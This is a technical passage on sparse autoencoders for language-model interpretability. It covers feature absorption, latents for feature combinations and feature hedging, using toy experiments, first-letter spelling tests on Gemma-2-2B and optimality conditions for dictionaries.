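The right-hand side removes $t a_p$ from the child's direction and changes the parent latent's value to compensate. At $t = 0$, this is the original description, and both latents fire. At $t = -1$, if the two strengths are equal, the parent latent's value is zero and the child latent adds $a_c + a_p$, which is absorption. At $t = -0.5$, the parent latent fires at half strength. At $t = 1$, the parent (dog) latent has a value of 2 on labradors and 1 on other dogs, and the child (labrador) latent subtracts part of the dog direction.

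Inputs with a dog but no labrador have the same code for every $t$, because $z_c$ is zero. An input with a labrador but no dog would distinguish $t = 0$ from other values, because the dog latent would have to equal $t z_c$. If $t$ is negative, a ReLU latent cannot have that value, and if $t$ is positive, the code uses an unnecessary latent. But nesting rules out such inputs. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not apply either, because it requires samples of every combination of features. The activations therefore determine the child's direction only up to adding a multiple of the parent's direction.

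Of this family, the sparsity penalty favours full absorption, $t = -1$. When decoder directions have length one, the L1 on a labrador input is $|1 + t|$ plus the length of $l - td$. For perpendicular features, this is 3.41 at $t = 1$, 2 at $t = 0$, 1.62 at $t = -0.5$ and 1.41 at $t = -1$. A small step from 0 towards −1 reduces the dog latent's value by the size of the step. It also lengthens the vector that the labrador latent must add, but by less than the step, because the two directions are not parallel. L1 therefore keeps falling until $t = -1$ for any cosine below 1.

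*A is for Absorption* proves a version of this for perpendicular features. It writes $\delta$ for $-t$, $p_{11}$ for the probability that both features are active, and $p_{10}$ for the probability that only the parent is. The expected L1 is then

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

so more absorption always costs less. For the dog and the labrador, this gives 0.50 at full absorption rather than 0.60. The proof allows the absorbing latent's decoder direction to grow to length 1.41, which keeps the latent's value at 1. Fixing the length reduces the saving without eliminating it.

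### Absorption in toy experiments

*A is for Absorption* also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The paper then made one of the rarer features active only when the common one was, without changing how often it appeared. That rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, while the latents for the other two rare features were still correct.

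The parent latent did not fire when the child was present because its encoder direction had gained a negative component along the child, making it roughly $d - l$ in our notation. This direction gives 1 on the activation $d$ and 0 on $d + l$. The decoder direction was still the parent's, so someone who checked only the decoder would have concluded that the autoencoder had recovered the parent.

Absorption is only partial when the parent's strength varies, because one latent with a fixed direction cannot represent a changing ratio between two features. In another run, where the parent's strength varied slightly, the child latent's value was about 1.27 whenever the child was present. The parent latent's value was 0.22 when the parent had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9, and zero at strength 0.75. The identity gives the same values with $t = -0.78$. The parent latent should output $1 - 0.78$,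 $0.9 - 0.78$, and zero, since the ReLU removes the negative value $0.75 - 0.78$. The child latent should output the length of $l + 0.78d$, which is 1.27.

A few exceptions to the nesting weaken absorption but do not remove it. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value on inputs with both features was 0.67, which corresponds to $t \approx -0.33$. On inputs with only the child, the child latent also adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction, which causes a small reconstruction error.

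The final toy experiment used a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty and keeps a fixed average number of active latents per input, here two. The data had twelve perpendicular features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and ten independent features on 15% of inputs each. The autoencoder again absorbed the parent into the child. Using one latent per active feature would require an average of $0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14$ latents, which is over the limit, and absorption reduces this to 1.90. Absorption therefore does not need an L1 penalty, but the experiment does not show whether it would still happen if the limit allowed one latent for every active feature.

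### Should a child be orthogonal to its parent?

We could choose $t$ to make the child's direction perpendicular to the parent's. For unit directions, $t$ must then be the cosine between them. If $d = (1, 0)$ and $l = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $t = 0.6$ and the child's direction becomes $(0, 0.8)$. The dog latent's value is then 1.6 on labradors and 1 on other dogs. We can't tell from the activations whether "labrador" overlaps with "dog" or is perpendicular to it and comes with an unusually strong dog feature. The perpendicular description of a labrador also has the highest L1 of the three, 2.4, compared with 2 for the original directions and 1.79 for absorption.

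Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give a reason to want orthogonality that doesn't depend on sparsity. In its last step, a language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by the inner product of the final activation with that token's own vector, called its unembedding. They argue that adding a direction for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely but should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. A direction that did change those odds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

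Adding a direction changes each token's score by the token's inner product with that direction. The odds among animal words therefore stay the same only if all of them, including "cat" and "dog", have the same inner product with the animal direction. Park and colleagues then scale the animal vector so that every animal word projects onto its tip. The mammal vector projects there too, so the difference between the mammal and animal vectors must be perpendicular to the animal vector. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) list this relation and similar ones for pairs of siblings in their conference slides for the paper.

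The mammal vector is the sum of the animal vector and a perpendicular addition, so it is not itself perpendicular to the animal vector. If the two parts have equal lengths, the mammal and animal vectors have a cosine of 0.71. In the dog and labrador example, the labrador vector corresponds to $d + l$, which a labrador latent adds under absorption. The perpendicular addition corresponds to $l$, which the labrador latent adds when both latents fire. The theory therefore describes how the two candidates are related, but doesn't determine which one to use. The theorem also assumes that there is a direction that changes "animal" without changing the odds within that category.

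Park and colleagues tested the predictions on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The vectors they estimated in Gemma and LLaMA-3, two families of open language models, had roughly the predicted geometry.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same test finds orthogonality even where it should not. In its experiments, the test found orthogonality among emotion words, although one would expect joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. It also found orthogonality for categories of random objects and for untrained unembeddings. The likely cause is whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards being perpendicular. Random vectors in Gemma's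 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.02.

A made-up hierarchy shows that the difference between a child feature and its parent can be perpendicular to the parent without any training. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular unit vectors. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and call a the only "lant". If the lant vector is the vector for a, and the blegg vector is the average of the vectors for a, b and c, then the blegg vector's inner product with the lant vector is 1/3, and so is its inner product with itself. The difference between the two vectors is therefore perpendicular to the blegg vector, even though the categories are arbitrary.

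Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, ran the test with a control that gave each child concept the wrong parent. In Gemma, the difference between a child and its true parent was close to perpendicular to the parent, while the wrong parents gave cosines far from zero. This doesn't answer the objection, because the control shows only that the child's words belong to the parent's set of words, which is also true of invented categories. In the six-token example, wrongly pairing "lant" with "rube" also gives a cosine far from zero, −0.5.

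Nava and Wyart's main result is a simpler explanation for the geometry. They found that how often two words co-occur falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. In vectors built from this curve alone, the difference between parent and child was also nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not exactly, even without noise. They conclude that the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

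The answer also depends on which vector represents a concept. The animal vector in these tests comes from the names of many animals, not from the word "animal" alone. In the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to a taxonomy of organisms, a word and its immediate parent have a cosine of 0.29. Subtracting the parent word's own vector from the child word's gives a vector that has a cosine of −0.60 with the parent, which is far from perpendicular.

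Simulations in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also produced nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts, given enough dimensions, regardless of how the concepts depended on each other. This makes orthogonality a plausible default, although the paper says the conditions for this result can fail in real language models. The result also means that orthogonality is weak evidence about whether two features are nested.

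Researchers often train autoencoders on a network's middle layers, but the argument from next-word probabilities applies only to its last step. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes this limit and adds that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Orthogonality between parent and child is best treated as a convention for a dog latent in a middle layer. It gives every child a definite direction, but nobody has shown that the network uses that direction.

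### Testing absorption with first letters

To look for absorption in a real model, researchers need a parent feature whose correct value they know on every input. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used spelling. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S", and anyone can check whether a word starts with S.

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers gave the model a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word for it to complete in the same way. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's position. A linear probe is a classifier, trained on labeled examples, that reads a property along one direction in the activation. They then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction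 was most similar to it.

No autoencoder matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the words a latent fires on that have the right letter) with recall (the share of the words with that letter that it fires on). Latents in autoencoders with a low L0 had high precision and low recall, and those in autoencoders with a high L0 had the reverse. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed from letter to letter.

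One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But the "short" latent's activation on "short" was about five times the first latent's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction.

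To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's decoder direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" latent to spell the word.

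The researchers turned this into an absorption rate in three steps:

1. They selected the main latents for a letter, adding another latent only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. They found words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these main latents were silent.
3. They measured the effect of removing each latent on those words. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

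The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It is probably too low, since it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction or the main latent still fires weakly, as it did in the toy experiments with varying strengths. The rate also cannot detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it makes its prediction, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

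Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. A wider dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and at a lower L0 there is more to gain from firing one fewer latent. This result counts against the hope that a larger dictionary will bring latents closer to the true features. The team also trained autoencoders on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption appeared in both models with an L1 penalty, and in Llama with TopK too. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *A is for Absorption* covered hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption, change the training objective instead.

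The team also tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and activating another letter's. With the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but results varied widely between words, with some edits succeeding completely and others having no effect. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off the S latent changes nothing for a word on which it was already inactive. However, the experiment did not isolate absorption as the cause.

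### A failure or an efficient code?

*A is for Absorption* calls absorption a failure because it makes latents unreliable as detectors. A researcher who looks at the S latent's strongest activations will see only words that start with S, and nothing will suggest that "short" is missing. For spelling, the researcher can find the missing words by checking a dictionary. But nobody has a complete list of the cases that a latent should cover if it seems to detect bias or deceptive behaviour, so missing cases could go unnoticed. Absorption also complicates explanations of how a model reaches an output, because a step that depends on "starts with S" may appear to depend on many latents for individual words.

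Absorption can be defended on the grounds that it removes redundancy from the code. In the first example, an input contains no dog, a labrador or some other dog, and both codes distinguish all three cases. Anyone who knows that labradors are dogs can infer from an active labrador latent that a dog is present. If a good code reconstructs the activation with as few active latents as possible, absorption is the correct output. Requiring the dog latent to fire as well adds a condition that is not in the training objective.

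Absorption also leaves the parent's direction intact. In the toy experiments, the dog latent's decoder direction is still correct, and the reconstruction of a labrador still contains it. Projecting the reconstruction onto that direction would find all the dogs, at least when the features are perpendicular. *A is for Absorption* suggests using the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions to discover which features are nested. But both methods use the decoder directions to work out what the code no longer shows, and both have to be applied to every feature of interest, whereas the appeal of a sparse code was that one could read a feature from a single latent.

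Absorption means fewer latents fire on each input, but someone who wants to tell from the latents whether a word starts with S needs to know every latent that has absorbed that feature. L0 and L1 do not measure this drawback, which gets worse in wider autoencoders because they absorb more.

The case against absorption seems stronger for spelling. The removal experiments show that the model uses the S component of "short" to find its first letter, as the task requires for any other S word. A latent that fires on all of these words would match that use better than one that skips a few. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment for dogs and labradors. If later layers respond to "dog" the same way for every breed, that would favour a dog latent that fires on all of them. If they respond only to particular breeds, one latent per breed would better describe what the network does.

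## If features often occur together, what should one latent represent?

Some features always occur together. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, the activations contain only a weighted sum of the two directions, and a single latent along that sum reconstructs them perfectly. For example, if the second feature is always twice as strong as the first, the directions $w_1 + 2v$ and $w_2 - v$ produce the same activations as $w_1$ and $w_2$ for any vector $v$, so no method that uses only the activations can find the original two directions.

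*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. One such assumption is that feature strengths are never negative. If the two strengths also vary independently, and each sometimes comes close to zero, the activations fill a wedge whose edges are the two feature directions. If the ratio between the strengths is fixed, there is no wedge, and the assumption doesn't help.

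Studying the rest of the network doesn't show whether the two features need separate latents either. A later layer that reads the first feature receives the same signal, up to scale, as one that reads the second. An experimenter could add $w_1$ alone to an activation and observe the effect, but the network never produces such an activation itself. One latent for the pair is therefore the best-supported output in this case.

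Most features that occur together also occur apart, so the activations may contain enough information to separate them. The training objective can still favour a latent for their combination or, if the dictionary is too small, one that mixes the features.

### Why combinations can cost less than parts

Suppose every input shows one of five colours and one of three shapes, and each colour and shape has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, with a strength of 1. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape needs eight latents, two of which fire on each input, for an L1 of 2. A dictionary with one latent for each pair, such as "red circle" or "red square", needs 15 latents, but only one fires on each input, with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so an autoencoder with at least 15 latents has fewer active latents and a lower L1 if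 it learns the pairs.

The colour and shape directions in this example are also ambiguous, because adding the same vector to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction leaves all 15 activations unchanged. The activations determine the difference between the red and blue directions, but not the red direction itself.

*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) cites toy experiments in which autoencoders learned such pairs instead of the parts. The experiments used two attributes with two values each, which we can call colour and shape, and a network that compressed them into two dimensions. The network put the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. When colour and shape had equal strengths, all the activations lay on the diagonals between the axes, and the autoencoders mostly learned the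 diagonals. It is hard to call this a mistake, since those activations contained no evidence of the axes.

The autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The diagonals no longer reduce L0, because an activation with strengths $a$ and $b$ usually needs two of them. But the L1 penalty is still slightly lower with the diagonals, where L1 is $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$ and averages 0.94, than with the original axes, where it is $a + b$ and averages 1.

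By the same calculation, latents for the parts have the lower L1 once inputs that show only one attribute make up more than about 22% of the data. In experiments with 50% and 75% such inputs, the autoencoders found the parts more often but still not reliably. Both rates are well above the threshold, so training must also have failed to find the best solution.

### Till's argument about rare features

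Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that learning combinations can also leave rare features without a latent. He imagines three features and three latents. The first two features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. The autoencoder could learn one latent per feature. Or it could use the three latents for the first feature, the second and their sum, and leave out the third.

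The encoder can implement the second option if feature strengths are fixed. For perpendicular features with strength 1, a latent with encoder direction $w_1 - w_2$ fires only when the first feature is active without the second, and one with direction $w_2 - w_1$ fires only when the second is active without the first. A latent with direction $w_1 + w_2$ and a bias of −1 fires only when both are active.

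Whether the rare third feature disappears depends on its frequency and the weight of the L1 penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the combination latent lowers the training loss by 0.056 each time the two common features occur together, while leaving out the third feature raises the loss by 0.90 each time that feature is active. Representing the combination instead of the third feature therefore gives a lower average loss if the combination is more than about 16 times as frequent. If the common features occur together on 20% of inputs, the dictionary loses any third feature that is active on fewer than about 1.2% of them. With a weight of 0.01, the combination would have to be about 170 times as frequent. A weaker penalty makes rare features less likely to be lost, but Till doubts that any setting does this and still gives a sparse code.

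Adding a fourth latent would let the autoencoder represent the rare feature if the two common ones always had the same ratio of strengths. If the ratio varies, the autoencoder may instead use the fourth latent for a second combination of the common features, with a different ratio. Till expects wide dictionaries to fill with combinations whose meanings differ only subtly.

Till uses this to reinterpret the splitting that Bricken and colleagues found. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network has many closely packed features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Till suggests that the network has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for each topic, and that wider dictionaries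 have latents for more combinations of these features.

Both accounts predict clusters of latents with similar directions. To distinguish the accounts, Till proposes penalising cosines between decoder directions and then checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose". A reader of his post tried such a penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, but this doesn't show whether the latents had come to represent separate features instead of combinations. In the two-dimensional toy model, a cosine penalty did not help, because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four original directions.

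An autoencoder with more latents than features can learn a latent for a combination of features, even when the features are independent. *Broken Latents* (2024) trained an autoencoder with eight latents on four perpendicular features, each active on 20% of inputs. Four latents learned one feature each, a fifth duplicated one of them, a sixth represented two features together, and the other two never fired. When the combination latent fired, the latents for those two features did not. A tied autoencoder learned only the four features and left the other latents unused.

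### When is a combination a feature?

Till defines a true feature as a linear direction that is "atomic" and has a causal effect on the network. Requiring features to be atomic excludes combinations by definition, so whether to accept that requirement depends on what the network does with combinations.

A network that composes colour and shape needs fewer directions than one that has a direction for each pair. With five colours and three shapes, eight directions cover all 15 pairs, including one that never appeared in training. A dictionary with one latent per pair has no latent for that missing pair, and anyone looking for red objects has to check three latents, one for each shape. If the network represents colour and shape separately, such a dictionary misdescribes it, however sparse the code is. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes this kind of composition from superposition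 because they generalise differently and let a later layer compute different functions linearly.

Suppose, however, that the network has something to represent about a pair that doesn't follow from its parts. If activations are only sums of colour and shape directions, then

$$x_{\text{red circle}} + x_{\text{blue square}} = x_{\text{red square}} + x_{\text{blue circle}}$$

and no linear reading can be high for both activations on the left and low for both on the right. A network that needs such a reading has to add a direction for at least one of the pairs, and the equation then fails. When that happens, the pair has a good claim to its own latent. A red circle can still matter to a later layer when the equation holds, since a threshold of 1.5 on the sum of "red" and "circle" would detect it. But in that case the later layer computes the combination, and the activation contains only the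 parts.

The relative strengths of features can also be meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) studies a small transformer that copies two items in order. The transformer has no separate feature for order and instead represents it by the relative strengths of other features. For example, the strengths might be 0.7 and 0.3 for one order and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other. Latents for the two items would then fire in both cases, and only their values would differ. A latent along the difference of the two directions would represent the order directly. The autoencoders in this study learned latents whose values tracked the order.

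Clarke and colleagues found similar cases in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of". When both fire, the text shifts from "many of" to "almost all of" as the first latent's value falls and the second's rises. These latents are best read together, but a separate latent for each mixture would add little. In GPT-2 Small, latents for different senses of "how" fire together when the sense is ambiguous. The researchers suggest that such co-occurrence could measure the model's uncertainty, which would be lost if a single latent replaced the pair.

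Clarke and colleagues also compared autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 49,152 latents. Most latents were close to independent, and the groups that fired together became fewer and smaller in wider dictionaries. The researchers find this reassuring because it suggests that people can interpret latents one at a time. But the same result would follow from Till's argument, because a wide dictionary can also reduce co-occurrence by replacing two latents that often fire together with one latent for the combination. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a sparse mixture of "meta-latents" from a smaller set can often approximate a single latent. The fall in co-occurrence therefore doesn't show that wider dictionaries have found the individual features.

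### What happens when there are too few latents

In Till's example, sparsity creates the combination. Hedging comes from a shortage of latents instead, and it can occur even without a sparsity penalty.

A simple case has two perpendicular features with strength 1, but only one latent. The first feature is active on 40% of inputs, the second on 20% and both together on 16%. If they were independent, they would occur together on only 8%. Let the latent be linear, with no ReLU, and let the autoencoder have a bias. In coordinates along the two features, the covariance matrix of the activations is

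$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances, $0.4 \times 0.6$ and $0.2 \times 0.8$, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariance, $0.16 - 0.4 \times 0.2$. Prieto and colleagues cite the classical result that a linear autoencoder reconstructs activations best by projecting them onto the directions in which they vary most. With one latent, that direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix, about $(0.85, 0.53)$.

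A latent that points along the first feature, $(1, 0)$, explains 60% of the variance, while the mixed latent explains 72%. Minimising squared error therefore gives the wrong direction if the aim is to recover a feature. If the features were independent, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and the best direction would be $(1, 0)$. The amount of mixing depends on the features' variances as well as their correlation. If both features had the same variance, even a tiny positive correlation would make $(0.71, 0.71)$ the best direction.

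Even a latent that fires exactly when the first feature is active can have the wrong direction, because its decoder still mixes in some of the second feature. The second feature is present on 40% of the inputs that have the first and on about 7% of those that don't, so the best decoder direction is proportional to $(1, 0.33)$, where 0.33 is the difference between these two rates.

### Hedging in toy experiments

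*Feature Hedging* tested single-latent autoencoders with a sparsity penalty on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs. When the second was independent of the first and active on 20%, the latent learned only the first feature. The decoder bias contained 0.2 of the second feature, which is that feature's average strength.

The researchers then tried three kinds of dependence:

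| Second feature active when the first is active | Second feature active when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | The first feature plus part of the second |
| 20% | 10% | The same mixture with a weak L1 penalty, the first feature alone with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first feature minus part of the second |

In the first case, nesting, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. An eigenvector calculation without a bias gives nearly the same ratio, 0.24. The mixing appeared in both the encoder and the decoder.

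A stronger L1 penalty helps only in the second case, where the second feature is sometimes active alone. A mixed latent also fires at those times, which increases the L1. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1 eliminated the mixing. Under nesting, the second feature is never active alone, so mixing it in causes no extra firing. A negative component also causes no extra firing.

With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with the weak penalty. Correlation caused problems only when one feature had no latent. The autoencoder also didn't learn Till's combinations, presumably because both features also appeared alone and it had no third latent to use for a combination.

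Larger autoencoders may behave differently. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used 256 features in 64 dimensions and varied how many were nested, the L1 penalty and the number of latents. None of the 200 training runs recovered all the features or produced a latent that met the study's definition of a merger of two features. A further 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. In the first 200 runs, reconstruction was almost perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was typically between 0.5 and 0.7.

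These data are harder than most toy data, with up to about eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions, and Plascencia tested only the standard L1 design. But the results show that an autoencoder can end up with neither clean features nor the two-feature mixtures found in the small experiments. Doubling the training time for one setting hardly changed the results.

### Hedging in language models

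Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so *Feature Hedging* used an indirect test. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. The researchers trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, then trained them on another 250 million both with and without 64 added latents. They compared the original latents' decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. Comparing decoders helps to exclude absorption, which leaves the parent latent's decoder direction intact.

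From this they subtracted the result for 64 random directions, which would capture about a sixth of a vector's length by chance in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The difference is the "hedging degree". They measured it in layer 12 for widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. It fell as width increased and was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but never reached zero. BatchTopK autoencoders had more hedging than L1 autoencoders, which fits the toy result that an L1 penalty can discourage positive mixing. Differences in L0, from about 5 to 200, had much less effect than width.

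The researchers added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces such links. Hedging is expected in a related pair like this, because "rel" also introduces links to other kinds of file.

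How the hedging degree changes with width is better evidence than its exact size. New latents point in directions where activations vary, and training probably moves old latents in those directions too. Random directions don't share this tendency, so subtracting a baseline computed from them may remove too little of this ordinary drift and leave some of it in a value above zero.

Hedging and absorption both put part of one feature into another feature's latent, but *Feature Hedging* distinguishes them as follows:

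| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Relationship between features | Nesting | Any correlation, including nesting |
| Where the mixing appears | Differently in encoder and decoder | Similarly in encoder and decoder |
| In wider dictionaries | More severe | Less severe |

Absorption can occur even when the nesting it requires has a few exceptions. Hedging depends on L0 as well as width, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds similar mixing of correlated features when L0 is too low. Width affects absorption and hedging in opposite ways, so a researcher who makes the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption gets more hedging.

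### Should a small dictionary drop features or blend them?

If features are independent, an autoencoder with too few latents drops some of them. *Broken Latents* trained one with five latents on 20 perpendicular features, whose strengths fell from 20 to 1 as their frequencies rose to 30%. Leaving out a feature increases the average squared reconstruction error by the feature's frequency times its squared strength. The autoencoder learned clean directions for the five features whose omission would add the most error, and left out the other 15.

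The researchers then made one of the ignored features active whenever either of two retained features was. In a tied autoencoder, the latents for the two retained features each came to include part of the ignored feature. Each also gained a negative component of the other, probably because the reconstruction would otherwise contain too much of the shared feature when both latents fired. In another run, the shared parent was the feature with the highest loss. Two latents then represented the parent and its two children, and the autoencoder used the freed latent for a feature it had previously dropped.

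*Feature Hedging* argues that a narrow autoencoder should use each latent for one feature and ignore the remaining features. This is better for anyone who wants to change the network's behaviour, because using a mixed latent to change one property also changes another. In the example with frequencies of 40% and 20%, adding the mixed latent's direction to an activation adds 0.53 of the second feature for every 0.85 of the first.

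Mixing does less harm to detection, as long as feature strengths are fixed. The mixed latent is 0.85 when only the first feature is active and 0.53 when only the second is, so a threshold between the two values still detects the first feature perfectly. But if the second feature had strength 2, the latent would be 1.05 when that feature was active alone, and the threshold would give a false detection of the first.

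Blending is better if the reconstruction will be used in place of the original activation. A dictionary that drops the second feature replaces it with a constant average, while the blended dictionary gives a better estimate based on whether the first feature is present. That estimate is often wrong for individual inputs, since 60% of inputs with the first feature lack the second, but the average squared error is lower.

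A blend can also be a fair description of a category. The direction $(1, 0.33)$ is the average activation when the first feature is present minus the average when it is absent, so the 0.33 belongs in a description of how inputs with that feature typically differ from the rest. Nabeshima uses the same idea to defend a general latent that includes a little of each child.

Someone who wants to name and manipulate individual features should prefer a dictionary that drops some features without mixing them into the remaining latents, even though its reconstruction is worse. Training on squared error doesn't favor that dictionary when the dropped features are correlated with the ones it keeps. *Feature Hedging* argues that this is usually the case in language models, because even very wide dictionaries miss features and almost every feature is probably correlated with some others.

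## Which overlapping features does the training objective preserve?

Absorption, latents for combinations and hedging all lower the training loss, but so far each has been explained separately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that cover much of all three. The conditions specify which sets of latents can form a local optimum, meaning a dictionary and codes that no small change would improve. Whether two latents can coexist in an optimum depends on the cosine between their decoder directions and on what each latent does when the other is inactive.

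Dorrell keeps the standard loss, with squared error and an L1 penalty, along with non-negative latents, unit-length decoder directions and a bias, but replaces the encoder's output with the code that minimises the loss for each activation. The analysis assumes nothing about where the activations come from, whereas Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem assumed that they are sparse sums of fixed directions. It therefore also applies to data that no list of features describes well. In signal processing, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) derived a similar condition in *Dictionary Identification* for dictionaries with only as many directions as dimensions.

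### The condition for two latents

Take latent 2's value, divide it by its average over all inputs, $\bar z_2$, and subtract 1. The result averages zero, and it equals −1 whenever the latent is silent. If the two decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, the pair can belong to an optimum only if

$$\min_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right)$$

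The negative of the cosine must lie within the range of latent 2's centred, rescaled values on inputs where latent 1 is inactive. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

The condition comes from a trade between the latents, the same one that led to absorption. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 = (z_1 - \varepsilon z_2)\,w_1 + z_2\,(w_2 + \varepsilon w_1)$$

Latent 1 now fires less, and latent 2 adds some of latent 1's direction. If $c$ is the cosine between the two latents' directions, L1 falls by $\varepsilon \bar z_2$ on latent 1 and rises by $\varepsilon c \bar z_2$ on latent 2, whose contribution gets longer. The net reduction is $\varepsilon(1-c)\bar z_2$.

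But latent 1 can't go below zero, and $z_1 - \varepsilon z_2$ would be negative wherever latent 1 was inactive and latent 2 is active. So latent 1 has to rise by a constant on every input, and the bias then subtracts that constant's contribution from the reconstruction. If latent 2 reaches at most $M$ on the inputs where latent 1 was inactive, the constant is $\varepsilon M$. The change therefore lowers the loss only if $(1-c)\bar z_2 > M$.

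The reverse trade makes latent 1 fire more and raises the penalty by $\varepsilon(1-c)\bar z_2$. Let $m$ be the lowest value of latent 2 while latent 1 is inactive. Latent 1 can then drop by $\varepsilon m$ on every input, so the trade lowers the penalty overall only if $m > (1-c)\bar z_2$. At an optimum, neither trade lowers the penalty, so $m \le (1-c)\bar z_2 \le M$. Dividing by $\bar z_2$ and subtracting 1 gives the condition.

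### Four relationships between features

Suppose each latent matches one binary feature, and latent 2 is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs. Its rescaled value is then −1 when the latent is off and $(1-q)/q$ when it is on.

| Relationship | Latent 2 while latent 1 is silent | Range for $-\cos\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Sometimes on, sometimes off | −1 to $(1-q)/q$ |
| Never off together | Always on | $(1-q)/q$ only |
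| Mutually exclusive, sometimes both off | Sometimes on, sometimes off | −1 to $(1-q)/q$ |
| Nested, with latent 1 as the parent | Always off | −1 only |

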